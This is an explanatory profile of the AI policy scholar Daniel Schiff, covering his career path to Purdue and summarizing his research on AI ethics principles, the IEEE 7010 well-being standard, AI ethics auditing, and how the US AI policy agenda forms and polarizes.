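# Daniel Schiff: from a public policy PhD at Georgia Tech to Purdue and the Governance and Responsible AI Lab

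## How did Daniel Schiff come to study AI policy and join Purdue?

Daniel S. Schiff is a technology policy scholar at Purdue University in West Lafayette, Indiana. He studies AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, company rules and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. Most of his research is about how organizations act, or fail to act, on their ethical commitments about AI, the contest over US AI policy, and the political effects of deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video made or altered with AI. He co-directs Purdue's Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL), which he founded with the political scientist Kaylyn Jackson Schiff.

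He became an associate professor on August 17, 2026. He had been an assistant professor since 2022, and earlier biographies, along with a few outdated ones, give that rank. The date comes from Purdue University's *Faculty promotions and tenure approved by trustees* (2026), which reports that the trustees approved the promotion on April 10, effective at the start of the new academic year, and promoted Kaylyn Schiff to the same rank that day. Michigan State University used the new title when it advertised one of his talks in the Quello Center's *Does Responsible AI Pay?* His directory page, Purdue University's *Daniel Schiff*, gives the new title in the heading but the old one in the biography below. The heading also lists a second appointment in Cornerstone, the university's liberal arts program.

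### Philosophy, social policy and Philadelphia's schools

Schiff gives the fullest account of why he made each move in an interview for the University of Pennsylvania's alumni pages, Easterly's *Shaping the future of responsible AI* (2026). The piece is friendly, and careers recounted after someone has become a professor tend to look more planned than they were. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs into 2026, gives firmer dates, which complicate his account in one or two places.

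Schiff earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy at Princeton in 2012, with a certificate in Values and Public Life. He wrote his thesis there on the ethics of artificial intelligence, and a piece of independent work titled "The Necessity of Sensory Perception for Machine Cognition." The teachers he credits include Victoria McGeer and Peter Singer, a philosopher known for his arguments about animals and global poverty, both of which Schiff says he cared about from early on. He told Easterly that his motives still draw on consequentialism (the view that outcomes decide whether an act is right), rule utilitarianism (the view that people should follow the rules that would do the most good if generally kept), and the ethics of care, which starts from people's relationships and their dependence on one another.

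Schiff says he left philosophy because he wanted to do good for large numbers of people, and he came to see policy as "the applied practice of ethics in many ways." He hoped to work on AI and social policy together, but in the early 2010s no such field existed. He applied to a single graduate program, Pennsylvania's Master of Science in Social Policy, because he liked the professors' research and wanted classmates who shared his commitment to social change. He finished it in 2013. He says it taught him that the problems his classmates worked on, from criminal justice to child welfare, were all connected.

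He then worked at the Philadelphia Education Fund, a nonprofit, as a research analyst and data manager from 2013 and as director of research, evaluation and planning from 2015 to 2017. Schiff remembers spending five years there, but it was closer to four according to the dates in his CV. His work covered college access, dropout prevention, science education, teacher preparation and fair school funding. He co-wrote a 2015 article on networks of teachers in Philadelphia, helped present a system for setting student growth goals in subjects outside the core curriculum, and in 2016 gave a talk on the city's education funding "or the lack thereof." He also took online courses in Python and R, programming languages that social scientists use for data analysis.

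None of this had anything to do with AI. On his website's *About* page, Schiff describes AI ethics and governance as a focus of his since the late 2000s, and the interest may well go back that far, but his CV shows a gap, with no publication or talk on AI between the 2012 thesis and 2019. During those years he gained practice in evaluating programs and an attachment to social policy, and both carried over into his later work. Even midway through his doctorate, his conference biography, Underline's *Daniel Schiff*, listed education, health and labor before AI ethics among the subjects he studied.

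### The doctorate at Georgia Tech

Schiff told Easterly that he went back for a PhD when AI finally became a public topic in the mid-2010s. He calls himself one of the first people to study AI policy formally, though this is hard to check. He recalls that he and his colleagues had to "build the field from scratch" because almost nobody else was working in it. He enrolled in the School of Public Policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta, where he specialized in science and technology policy and minored in quantitative methods.

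His first publication on AI was a 2019 article with the ethicist Jason Borenstein on how doctors should tell patients about AI's role in their care. He later wrote about AI in schools and its effects on workers' well-being, and reviewed AI ethics principles with Borenstein and others. These principles are published statements by governments, companies and other bodies about the values AI should respect, such as fairness or transparency. From 2018 to 2020 he was secretary of the group that wrote IEEE 7010, an engineering association's standard for assessing AI's effects on human well-being.

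Schiff also spent a good part of his time studying how science and engineering students come to feel responsible for the effects of their work on society. From 2018 to 2022 he was a research assistant on a project under Colin Potts, funded by the National Science Foundation through a program for "ethical STEM". The researchers followed undergraduates over time, using both quantitative and qualitative methods. Schiff wrote most of the resulting papers with Borenstein and the computer scientist Ellen Zegura, and the papers kept appearing long after he left Georgia Tech.

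The first, from 2020, connects students' sense of personal and professional responsibility to engineering ethicists' distinction between microethics, the conduct of individual engineers, and macroethics, the obligations of the profession. A 2022 paper on the attitudes of computer science students won two best-paper awards from the American Society for Engineering Education. Later articles covered community engagement (2024) and the influences that help or hinder students' sense of responsibility (2025). Schiff also taught Georgia Tech's undergraduate course on computing and society. The research bears on AI governance because laws and company rules affect AI systems partly through the people who build them, and universities train many of those people before employers or regulators can influence them.

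He presented his dissertation proposal on September 9, 2021. Georgia Tech's *PhD Proposal by Daniel Schiff* (2021) lists five committee members: Juan Rogers of the School of Public Policy as chair, Borenstein from the same school, Zegura from computer science, the political scientist Natália Bueno of Emory University, and Scott Ganz of Georgetown University's business school. Four of the five were or became his co-authors. Bueno worked with Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff on research about politicians who dismiss true stories as fake. Ganz and Schiff developed a method for detecting coalitions inside organizations, which they first demonstrated in 2018 on the Baseball Writers Association and published in *Management Science* in 2025. Schiff's later research draws on nearly all of the committee's disciplines.

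Schiff's finished dissertation, which the university dates June 2, 2022, is *Setting the Agenda for AI*. Its central idea is agenda-setting, the contest over which problems and solutions policymakers take up, which comes before any vote on a bill. Legislators have limited attention, and a problem that never gets any of it will not produce a law, however serious it is. People who define a problem early also have a head start in defining the remedy. Schiff asked which issues, actors and attempts at influence counted most while the US agenda on AI was still forming.

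To answer that, he analyzed federal policy documents on AI to see which issues they raised. He then collected what federal policymakers, the media and members of the public were writing about AI, in the press and on social media, and analyzed the text using time series methods. These methods let a researcher check whether one group's attention to a topic tends to rise before another's. Such a pattern suggests that the first group may be influencing the second, though both may be reacting to the same event.

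The dissertation addresses that weakness with a field experiment on state legislators going about their ordinary work. Schiff randomly assigned them messages containing persuasive stories or technical information and measured how much they engaged with each. Because the assignment was random, a difference in engagement between the groups can be attributed to the message, within the limits of random error. Overall, he concluded that experts, more than the public, were driving the agenda.

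In other work, Schiff has used survey experiments, in which researchers show randomly chosen groups of respondents different material and measure how it changes their answers. He, Kaylyn Schiff and three colleagues used one to study how citizens see the use of AI in policing. Surveys are easier to control and can test situations that have not happened yet, but they record what people say they think. Studying how legislators respond to messages at work takes more trouble, but it is worthwhile in a study of political influence because a response is an action, even if a small one.

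### JPMorgan Chase and Purdue

Schiff had not applied for any private-sector jobs, but in 2022, after finishing his PhD, he became the first Responsible AI Lead at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, with the rank of senior executive director. He told Easterly that he spent a year there launching the bank's Responsible AI program. He said he saw the post as a chance to use his training in applied ethics at an organization with global reach. He acknowledges that finance is not his "home turf," and says he made personal sacrifices to bring about change there and is proud of the courage it took.

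Little public information exists about what he did. In JPMorgan Chase's *CEO letter to shareholders 2022*, published in April 2023, chief executive Jamie Dimon wrote that the bank had "an interdisciplinary team of ethicists" to help prevent unintended misuse of AI, anticipate regulation and promote trust with clients and communities. In the same passage, he wrote that the bank employed more than 900 data scientists, 600 machine learning engineers and a separate AI research group of 200. Dimon did not name the ethics team's members, but Schiff lists the letter in his CV as coverage of the initiative he founded.

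Beba Cibralic, a philosopher who was also a Responsible AI lead at the bank from 2022 to 2024, describes the job in *Cibralic CV* as mapping ethical risks across the development of AI systems, advising on particular uses of data and AI, and establishing good practice. Cibralic also developed the bank's first firmwide beginners' training in AI ethics and designed workshops that drew more than 400 people. Schiff's duties probably overlapped with these, though he was setting up the program and may have spent more of his time on its structure and less on individual cases.

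Neither source shows how much power the ethicists had, for instance whether they could stop a project or only advise on it. The bank's own statement, J.P. Morgan's *Deploying responsible AI*, is too general to help. In it, Drew Cukor, the executive in charge of what the bank called AI transformation, talks about balancing concerns such as privacy and explainability against resources and business impact. An industry ranking that Purdue's directory page cites as putting the bank first in responsible AI doesn't help either, because Dimon's letter describes that index as a benchmark of banks' AI maturity, which is much broader than ethics.

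In his CV, Schiff dates his Purdue appointment from 2022 and marks his JPMorgan post, from 2022 to 2023, as "on Industry Leave," which means that he held the faculty position while he worked at the bank. His older *Curriculum Vitae*, on Purdue's site, has the same entry, and in the interview he recalls receiving the two offers at the same time. On his website, however, he places the bank job "before academia." He uses that phrase to cover his work on the IEEE standard too, which he did as a doctoral student, so he seems to be using "academia" loosely to mean his working life as a professor.

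Schiff studies how companies handle AI ethics and has built a corporate ethics program himself. That experience gives him knowledge few political scientists have, but also a stake in the idea that such programs can work, which is relevant when reading what he writes about them.

The only reason Schiff gives for joining Purdue is that it seemed a great school for continuing interdisciplinary work on AI policy with ethics at its center. The university is strong in engineering and science. He has taught courses there on public policy, on "AI, Power, & Society" and on technology and ethics in public administration. Since 2025 he has also served on the university's review board for data and AI ethics. When Easterly asked which accomplishments meant the most to him, he put mentoring students first, ahead of the IEEE standard, the year at the bank and the lab.

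## What did Schiff find about turning AI ethics principles into practice?

By mid-2019, more than a hundred governments, companies and nonprofits had published AI ethics principles. Schiff started by comparing what they promised. He then asked why the promises often failed to change how companies build AI, helped write a standard meant to fix that, and interviewed the people companies hire to check their AI systems.

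### What the documents promise

Earlier reviews had mostly condensed AI ethics principles into five to ten themes and found broad agreement. In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (2021), Schiff, Borenstein, Kelly Laas and Justin Biddle looked for disagreement. Their team included two philosophers and a librarian with expertise in ethics codes. From 224 candidates, they selected 112 documents from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. They excluded laws, technical standards and ordinary academic papers.

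The team scored every document on 25 topics. A topic got 0 if absent, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive discussion. The coders judged substance relative to length, so a single clear sentence in a one-page code could earn a 2. Two people scored each document separately and then settled their differences, which took more than 40 hours of discussion. Schiff was one of the two coders for every document, which kept the scoring consistent but meant that any quirk in his reading would affect the whole dataset.

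| | Governments and intergovernmental bodies | NGOs | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Average number of topics covered, out of 25 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Average score per topic, from 0 to 2 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Share discussing law in some detail | more than half | one in three | one in five |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |

Governments, NGOs and companies all emphasized social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability. Governments wrote more about unemployment and economic growth, NGOs wrote more about accountability, misuse and misinformation, and companies focused more on problems that may have engineering solutions, such as biased algorithms. About three quarters of company documents came from a single organization or a small committee, while about three quarters of government documents had wider involvement.

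Companies scored lower for depth partly because they covered fewer topics. When the team left out topics that a document never mentioned, all three groups averaged between 1.5 and 1.63, so companies treated the topics they did cover about as fully as the other groups. Their documents were also much shorter. Schiff and colleagues argue that the decision to write so little is itself meaningful. That is partly fair, but a company may keep its detailed rules in internal policies that outsiders never see.

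Subjects such as AI's psychological effects, its effects on relationships between people, and existential threats got little attention from anyone. The documents that discussed existential threats mostly called them uncertain or unrealistic. The sample closed more than three years before ChatGPT came out, and a new one might well look different.

The team had also considered recording other categories, such as whether each organization planned to monitor or evaluate its own conduct. They dropped some of these because the documents were too sparse or vague to score reliably, and they call this "arguably a finding in itself."

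### Six explanations for the gap

In *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI* (2021), Schiff, Bogdana Rakova, Aladdin Ayesh and two other co-authors offer six explanations for why companies' AI ethics principles do not turn into practice. The article concentrates on companies because they develop most AI.

**Incentives.** Some critics accuse companies of "ethics washing," or publishing principles to protect their reputations while avoiding real accountability. A milder criticism is that firms put profit and legal risk first, so they never build processes that would let their staff weigh anything else. Schiff and his colleagues lean toward a charitable reading, seeing a company as a set of competing coalitions, some of whose members care about ethics.

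**Complexity.** Engineers tend to look at a single product and the physical harm it could do, but many of AI's effects come from lots of systems acting together over time. For example, social media algorithms that steer people toward entertaining videos also feed political polarization. A review of one product could easily miss such effects.

**Disciplines.** An engineer who wants to make a system fair has to choose among measures of fairness that involve trade-offs. Even with a well-chosen measure, a judge who uses the system in sentencing may trust it too much or too little. Ethicists and social scientists notice such problems, but their proposals can be too vague for an engineer to use, or too ambitious, like changing the structure of capitalism.

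In the "many hands" problem, each group can reasonably believe that dealing with wider harms is someone else's job. Engineers may expect executives or compliance staff to do it, and managers may think their main duty is to shareholders. Ethicists may sit on an outside advisory board with no real say.

**Knowledge.** Someone in the company may know about an ethical problem, but the people making the decision may never hear about it. Software teams have routines for flagging bugs, but if they have none for ethical concerns, they may never raise them.

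Researchers have produced so many checklists, software packages and methods for responsible AI, often with little guidance on how to use them, that few people have time to work out which ones are any good. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020), an earlier version of the article by the same five authors, cites a review that counted 106 such tools.

The 2020 version had only five explanations, none about incentives. It discussed companies' motives in its introduction, then moved on to organizational problems. The 2021 version put incentives first, added the point about knowledge, and merged a separate explanation about the division of labor into "many hands."

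The change matters because the explanations call for different remedies. Better tools and mixed teams will help a company that wants to act on its principles and doesn't know how, but they will do little for one that would prefer not to. The article draws its explanations from earlier research and does not measure how much each one contributes, so a regulator can't use it to decide which to tackle first. The gap between principles and practice seems real, and it is not confined to technology firms. Cools (2026), in *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, interviewed 22 experts about transparency and explainability at the BBC and found a gap there too.

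As a remedy, Schiff and colleagues propose that companies adopt one overarching framework and fit the narrower tools inside it. It should meet six criteria:

- broad enough to cover AI's many effects on people;
- operationalizable, meaning that it turns goals into specific actions with a named person responsible for each;
- flexible across different systems and organizations;
- iterative, so that the company repeats it as the system or its setting changes;
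- guided, with instructions that a moderately skilled user can follow;
- participatory, drawing in several disciplines and the people whom the system affects.

They think impact assessment comes closest, provided the company measures effects rather than guessing at them. They concede that it is weak on guidance, because nobody can write a manual that matches every possible harm to a fix.

### IEEE 7010 and a forest

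Their main example is IEEE 7010-2020, a standard on AI and human well-being, and Schiff was secretary of its working group. They disclose that they helped develop the standard, so their endorsement is not independent.

Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020) describe IEEE 7010 as a "recommended practice," which is weaker than a full standard, which sets out what users must do, but stronger than a guide, which sets out what they may do. Companies adopt it voluntarily. It covers twelve areas of life: satisfaction with life, emotion, psychological well-being, health, work, education, the economy, the environment, community, culture, government and human settlements.

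The 2020 paper on the principles gap describes a hypothetical company whose software picks sites for new forests based on how much carbon the trees would store. Under IEEE 7010, the company would carry out five activities.

1. **Ask what the system does and to whom.** The company writes down what the system is, what problem it solves, who will use it (including people it did not have in mind), who else it may affect, and what good or harm is likely. Then it asks those people. Here they include local officials, landowners, conservation groups, businesses and native communities who live off the land.
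2. **Choose what to measure.** The company may have been tracking only the area of forest. After these conversations it might add tropical disease, economic losses from natural disasters, and residents' say in planning. For each measure it records the source, the reason for choosing it, the area of life it belongs to and any changes made to it.
3. **Collect data.** The company takes a baseline from the people whom the software affects and from a statistically similar group, and then keeps measuring over time.
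4. **Analyze the data and improve the system.** The company could make the model take disaster risk into account. Or it could send the model's suggestions to a board of local stakeholders, who might object to a site because of its wildlife or how native people use it.
5. **Repeat.** The company refines both the software and the assessment as it learns more.

The comparison group is the most valuable part of the method, because without one a company could credit or blame its software for changes that would have happened anyway. It is also the hardest part. Rates of tropical disease change for many reasons, and few companies could show that tree-planting software had affected them. Schiff and colleagues admit that tying a change to a particular product is difficult, but they see that as a reason to improve the method rather than abandon it. The standard also leaves each company to decide what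 to do about bad results. When they wrote, there were no case studies of its use.

The Quello Center's announcement of Schiff's talk goes too far in calling IEEE 7010 "the first AI ethics standard." The British Standards Institution published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design and use of robots, four years earlier, in 2016. BS 8611 is a national document about robots, not an international one about AI in general, but robots that act autonomously are a large part of its subject. The 2020 article on IEEE 7010 makes narrower, more defensible claims. It describes the standard as "one of the first" international standards on AI's social and ethical implications and, as far as its authors knew, the first industry standard on AI and well-being. IEEE 7010 was also the first standard to appear in IEEE's own series on AI ethics. The home page of Schiff's website mentions his role as secretary but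 doesn't call the standard the first.

### What AI ethics auditors do

A company that follows IEEE 7010 largely assesses its own work. An AI ethics audit checks an AI system or its maker against ethical or governance criteria, which can come from laws, industry standards or the company's own principles. The auditor may work for the company or come from outside.

For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people who do this auditing at 23 organizations in seven countries. Nine organizations were in the United States, six in Spain, three in Canada, two in the United Kingdom, and one each in Australia, India and Singapore. Eighteen audited other organizations, and five had auditors on their own staff. More than half were start-ups. The interviews took place between April and August 2022, while Schiff was moving from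 his doctorate to the responsible AI job at JPMorgan Chase.

Companies usually buy audits of their own systems, most often because they fear regulation. Of 324 interview passages about motives, 104 mentioned regulation and 69 mentioned reputation. Auditors brought up the European Union's AI Act far more than any other law, although it was only a proposal at the time. Some described clients who called after a public scandal, and others described clients where one or two senior leaders believed in the work. Several said that companies that started out of fear came to see audits as a way to get better models.

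Some auditors look at governance, meaning how a company develops and oversees its AI systems in general. Others examine particular algorithms, including their data, performance and results. Both kinds of audit follow the stages of a financial audit (planning, performing and reporting), and most of the work is listing risks and testing models. The tests focus on bias, privacy and explainability. An auditor might remove some of a model's inputs and show that it then treats two groups more equally. When fairness and accuracy conflict, the client decides how to balance them.

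This is close to the narrow list of technical topics that companies favored in their published principles. The auditors were much more likely to talk to data scientists and risk managers than to the public or vulnerable groups. Their reports almost always stayed inside the company. Many auditors had no specific measure of whether an audit had succeeded, and some told the interviewers they had not really thought about it.

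Independence is another weak point. Outside auditors often worked as consultants to the same clients and hoped for repeat business, and many said that what they did might not be "true" auditing. Financial auditors can also want to keep a client, but they work under established rules about independence and evidence. AI auditors had no agreed tests even for common problems such as bias. Many clients could not say where their data came from or list the models they were running, and one British auditor said, "Our clients are nowhere near ready to perform audits."

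These interviews are some of the best evidence for the explanations in the 2021 article. Auditors described teams that worked on the same issue without speaking to one another (the problem of many hands) and companies that could not find the people who had made past decisions about a model (the problem of knowledge). Incentives also feature more prominently in the interviews than in the 2020 version. One auditor said companies were not budgeting for AI ethics because no well-defined regulation required it. If that is typical, clear legal requirements would probably do more than another framework, though auditors have an interest in laws that create demand for audits.

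Despite these weaknesses, Schiff and colleagues argue that the field is in transition rather than failing, and that auditors are doing useful work by turning vague rules into procedures. That may be right, but the study can't establish it. The researchers interviewed auditors and did not compare audited systems with unaudited ones, so whether audits reduce harm is still unknown. Their sample also comes almost entirely from the private sector and predates the release of ChatGPT.

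### Does the public reward ethical companies?

Reputation was the auditors' second most common explanation for why companies pay for audits, but an audit can only help a company's reputation if customers notice and care. Schiff has been testing whether they do with survey experiments in the United States and Germany on companies' AI ethics strategies. The full results are not public. Schiff's CV lists "Certifying Trust," a 2025 conference paper with Kaylyn Schiff and two others on how ethics commitments and audits affect public trust in AI, but no published article.

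In a similar study, *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) showed people descriptions of AI companies that varied in five respects, including data quality, reliability and adherence to standards. Transparency and benevolence raised trust the most. This suggests that a company can gain by explaining its technology clearly and showing that it answers to society. But people in a survey can say they trust a company without having to pay more or accept a worse product, as customers may have to.

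Schiff's other project looks at behavior. According to the Quello Center, it tracks the use of Claude and ChatGPT after their makers, Anthropic and OpenAI, made contrasting decisions during a Pentagon dispute over safeguards on military AI. The results are not public either. The study has the advantage of observing choices between real products, but it did not randomly assign people to hear about the dispute. If more people used Claude afterwards, they might have approved of Anthropic's decision or simply heard of Claude for the first time in the news. New models and price changes could also affect usage. Separating these explanations would require knowing why people switched and following them long enough to see whether they stayed.

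## What did Schiff find about who sets the US agenda on AI?

Many of the auditors Schiff interviewed said their clients were worried about future AI laws. The scope of those laws depends on what policymakers see as AI's problems, and Schiff's dissertation is about how they form those views. Its three studies later came out as journal articles.

All three rely on issue frames, ways of presenting a subject that stress one side of it. A politician can describe facial recognition as a promising industry, as something China may do better, or as a cause of wrongful arrests. The first description suggests more research money, the second a tougher line on China, and the third limits on the police. Schiff follows three frames for AI: innovation (productivity and economic growth), geopolitics (mostly competition with China) and ethics (such as bias, safety and human rights).

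### Ethics in federal documents

For *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), Schiff read 63 documents that the federal government had posted on AI.gov as its key AI strategy documents. They date from 2016 to 2020, total about 2,300 pages and come mainly from the executive branch.

Schiff used the Multiple Streams Framework, political scientist John Kingdon's theory of how issues reach the policy agenda. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem government should address, often because of a statistic or a striking event. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions and drop those that seem unworkable or clash with policymakers' values. In the political stream, the public mood, interest groups and the party in power affect what policymakers will listen to. Advocates, or "policy entrepreneurs," try to join a problem to a solution when the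 politics are favorable.

Schiff found the innovation frame in 59 of the documents, ethics in 57 and geopolitics in 37. But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4.

The documents rarely cite events involving ethics as reasons to pay attention to AI. About 96% of the events they cite concern economic, technical or military matters, such as AI's victories at chess and Go. Only 10 documents mention a scandal, disaster or protest, although the press had covered biased hiring software and wrongful arrests. The 96% also includes warnings from experts, which could have been about ethics, but Schiff says these hardly appear.

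The proposed solutions are similar. Just over half fall into four groups: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training for technical workers.

Agencies mentioned ethics widely, but it shaped few of their solutions, partly because they put it in introductions and mission statements and wrote less about it in specific recommendations. They also often treated ethics as a means to other goals. The Commerce Department, for example, worried that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology." An agency with that worry may try to win the public's trust without doing much about the bias.

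Schiff suggests three deeper reasons. Officials may favor ethical problems that seem to have technical fixes, such as privacy. They may also avoid ideas that go too far for US politics. Calls to retrain workers appear throughout the documents, but so few documents propose a stronger safety net or redistributive taxes that he left those ideas out of his analysis. And each agency sticks to the issues it knows. The federal road safety agency can deal with crashes by self-driving cars, but it has no obvious way to deal with inequality. All three reasons are plausible, but Schiff could not test them because finished documents don't record which ideas officials considered and rejected.

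The public also plays a small part. It comes up in 46 documents, but only 24 propose engaging it and 13 mention public opinion. Plans to involve experts often specify roles, institutions and timelines.

Schiff did all the coding himself. He recoded some documents to check his consistency, but he didn't have a second coder, although the review of 112 AI ethics documents did. Another reader would probably get similar counts of documents that mention ethics, but would be less likely to agree with him on whether a passage treats ethics as a goal or as a means.

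The result also depends on how Schiff classified the problems. He put privacy, safety, transparency, trust and accountability in a "hybrid" category, which left only about 16% of the problems as clearly social or ethical. Someone who counted privacy and safety as ethical problems would find an agenda more concerned with ethics. Schiff also acknowledges that turning an ethical worry into routine engineering practice may be a kind of progress, even if officials then stop talking about the people it protects.

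### Stories in legislators' inboxes

In late 2021, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff tested what gets policymakers' attention. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices across the country, as they report in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023).

They randomly assigned the offices to six versions of the email. Each version contained a story, expert information, or only background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. In a London School of Economics blog post, Schiff and Schiff give two examples of the stories: one about the growing rivalry between the US and China, and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar on AI.

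The Schiffs measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. They conclude that the two worked equally well, since the gap is too small to show that stories are better. This surprised them, because people in AI policy put so much faith in technical expertise and governments have set up task forces and fellowships to gain more of it. The ethics emails did as well as the competition emails among both Democrats and Republicans.

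Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed AI laws. This is a problem for anyone trying to inform legislators, because the offices with the fewest resources probably need the help most.

A click is weak evidence of influence on policy. It takes a second, a staff member may be the one clicking, and people click out of curiosity or even disagreement. Signing up for a webinar takes more commitment, but the Schiffs did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, sponsored a bill or voted differently. The percentages are also relative to the background email, so if few offices responded to that one, a 34% increase could still be a small number of offices. And the background email linked to the think tank's website, which is less interesting than a story about a wrongful arrest. Comparing stories with expert information is therefore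 more informative than comparing either with the background email.

### Does Congress follow the public?

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Schiff asked whether members of Congress take up AI after the public does. He collected 4.9 million posts on Twitter (now X) with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He identified frames by keywords, so one post could have several or none.

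He then compared the weekly totals. The last two columns of the table show how many more posts Congress made in a week when the public's posts were one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation measures how much a number typically varies.

| Frame | Public posts | Congressional posts | Usual congressional posts per week | Extra congressional posts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI posts | 4,895,518 | 1,477 | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% |
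| Innovation | 925,642 | 417 | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% |
| Ethics | 242,804 | 413 | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% |
| Geopolitics | 189,640 | 187 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% |

Only the results for all AI posts and for innovation were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a link that strong. In the other direction, a similar rise in congressional posts went with an increase of only 1% to 3% in the public's posts. That contrast is weak evidence of who was leading whom, because Congress posted so rarely that one or two extra posts were a large percentage increase.

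These figures compare posts from the same week, so they can't show whose attention came first. Schiff therefore ran a second analysis that used each group's posts from the previous two weeks to predict what all the groups would post next. The pattern was much the same. Public attention came before congressional attention for AI in general and for innovation, but not detectably for ethics or geopolitics. The public's posts accounted for about 9% to 10% of the variation in how much Congress posted about AI.

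Schiff warns that one group moving first doesn't show that it caused the other to follow, since both may be responding to the same events. He thinks the one-sided pattern makes a hidden common cause less likely. But this is only weak evidence, because the pattern would also be one-sided if the public reacted faster to the same news.

The result for ethics also doesn't rule out public influence. The estimated increase was 13%, which is not tiny, and Congress made only about two posts a week on the subject, so a real effect could easily go undetected. People who use the hashtag #AI don't represent the public as a whole, and Schiff thinks this helps explain why they post so much about innovation.

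Congress became more interested in ethics anyway. The share of its AI posts that used the ethics frame rose from almost nothing in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, while the public's share rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Something other than the public's posts probably caused most of the change in Congress. Researchers and advocacy groups are likely candidates, given how state legislators responded to a think tank's emails about ethics. Their influence would fit the dissertation's conclusion that experts mostly drive the agenda, but Schiff did not trace where Congress got its ideas.

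### How AI policy becomes partisan

All this research covers a period when AI was not a very partisan issue. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Robin Jacobson of the University of Puget Sound and the two Schiffs ask why it wasn't, and what might change that. They name four possible triggers of partisan conflict:

- how people define the problem;
- which policy tools they propose;
- which stakeholders take part;
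- which existing area of policy, or "subsystem," the issue becomes attached to.

They surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states. The response rate was about 2%, and those who replied may well have cared more about AI than their colleagues. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of the Democrats and 70% of the Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than not too difficult to address. They disagreed more about remedies, as 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans chose formal government regulation. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

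Jacobson and colleagues also studied laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. Idaho's 2019 law is about software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial, and all four triggers came up in the debate.

The bill's supporters first said that the software could be racially biased, which some legislators disputed. The sponsor, Greg Chaney, a Republican, then emphasized transparency, arguing that nobody could see how the software weighed different factors. Legislators also dropped the bill's requirement to show that the software was free of bias, but kept the requirement to open its documents to the public, with no exception for trade secrets.

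The most active stakeholder was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurance companies, which lose business when courts release people without bail. AI threatened the industry, so the coalition lobbied for regulation, which made the bill easier for Republicans to support. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance program. This helped turn a debate about criminal justice into one about how government uses AI, and the bill passed unanimously. Jacobson and colleagues call this shift "subsystem shopping," or looking for the policy area with the friendliest politics.

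Idaho fits the theory well, but it is not a hard test. All four factors shifted in the same direction, so the case can't show which of them mattered. Republicans also dominated the legislature, so a unanimous vote there is weak evidence of how the parties would cooperate where both have power.

Two Colorado laws make a better comparison. In 2021, a law on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. It set insurers against civil rights and consumer groups, and no academics testified. The next year, a fairly strict law on facial recognition, which covered schools as well as the police, won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and the companies that made the technology had few allies.

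Jacobson and colleagues argue that the chances for cooperation narrowed over time. The Illinois case supports this. A 2019 law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews had bipartisan support, but some Republicans opposed a 2021 amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race. In Colorado, though, the parties moved closer together between 2021 and 2022. The data end in 2022, so the case that AI has since become more partisan rests on other evidence, such as newer opinion polls and the federal government's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The case studies also include only laws that passed, and adding bills that failed because of partisanship might change the conclusion.

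### Schiff's views on participation, global governance and frontier risk

Schiff gives his own views most fully in a handbook chapter, *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (2026). He compares AI with aviation, climate change, organic food and open-source software, which governments or communities have learned to manage.

Schiff thinks international AI governance most resembles climate governance, in which countries agree on broad goals and then set their own rules with little enforcement. The comparison is unflattering, since he also notes that most countries have missed their climate targets. Some people have proposed an AI body with inspection powers like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, or a shared research center like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Schiff judges that a scientific advisory panel, like the one on climate change, has gained more support than either.

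Schiff compares AI auditing to organic food labels, because food producers can often choose a favorable label or auditor. He found similar conflicts of interest when he interviewed AI auditors. He still thinks well-designed audits and certification could work.

Schiff writes that sharing control with the public could make AI systems more legitimate and accountable, but he takes seriously the worries that it may not be feasible, that most people know too little about AI, and that organizations may consult the public just for show. He also sees why companies have so much influence, since they have much of the expertise and most of the inside information. In the 2024 article, he suggested giving the public a larger role through education and specialized forums, and warned against assuming that the public will be the voice of ethics. His CV lists several talks in 2025 and 2026 on a survey experiment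 about whether AI literacy leads people to take part in AI policy.

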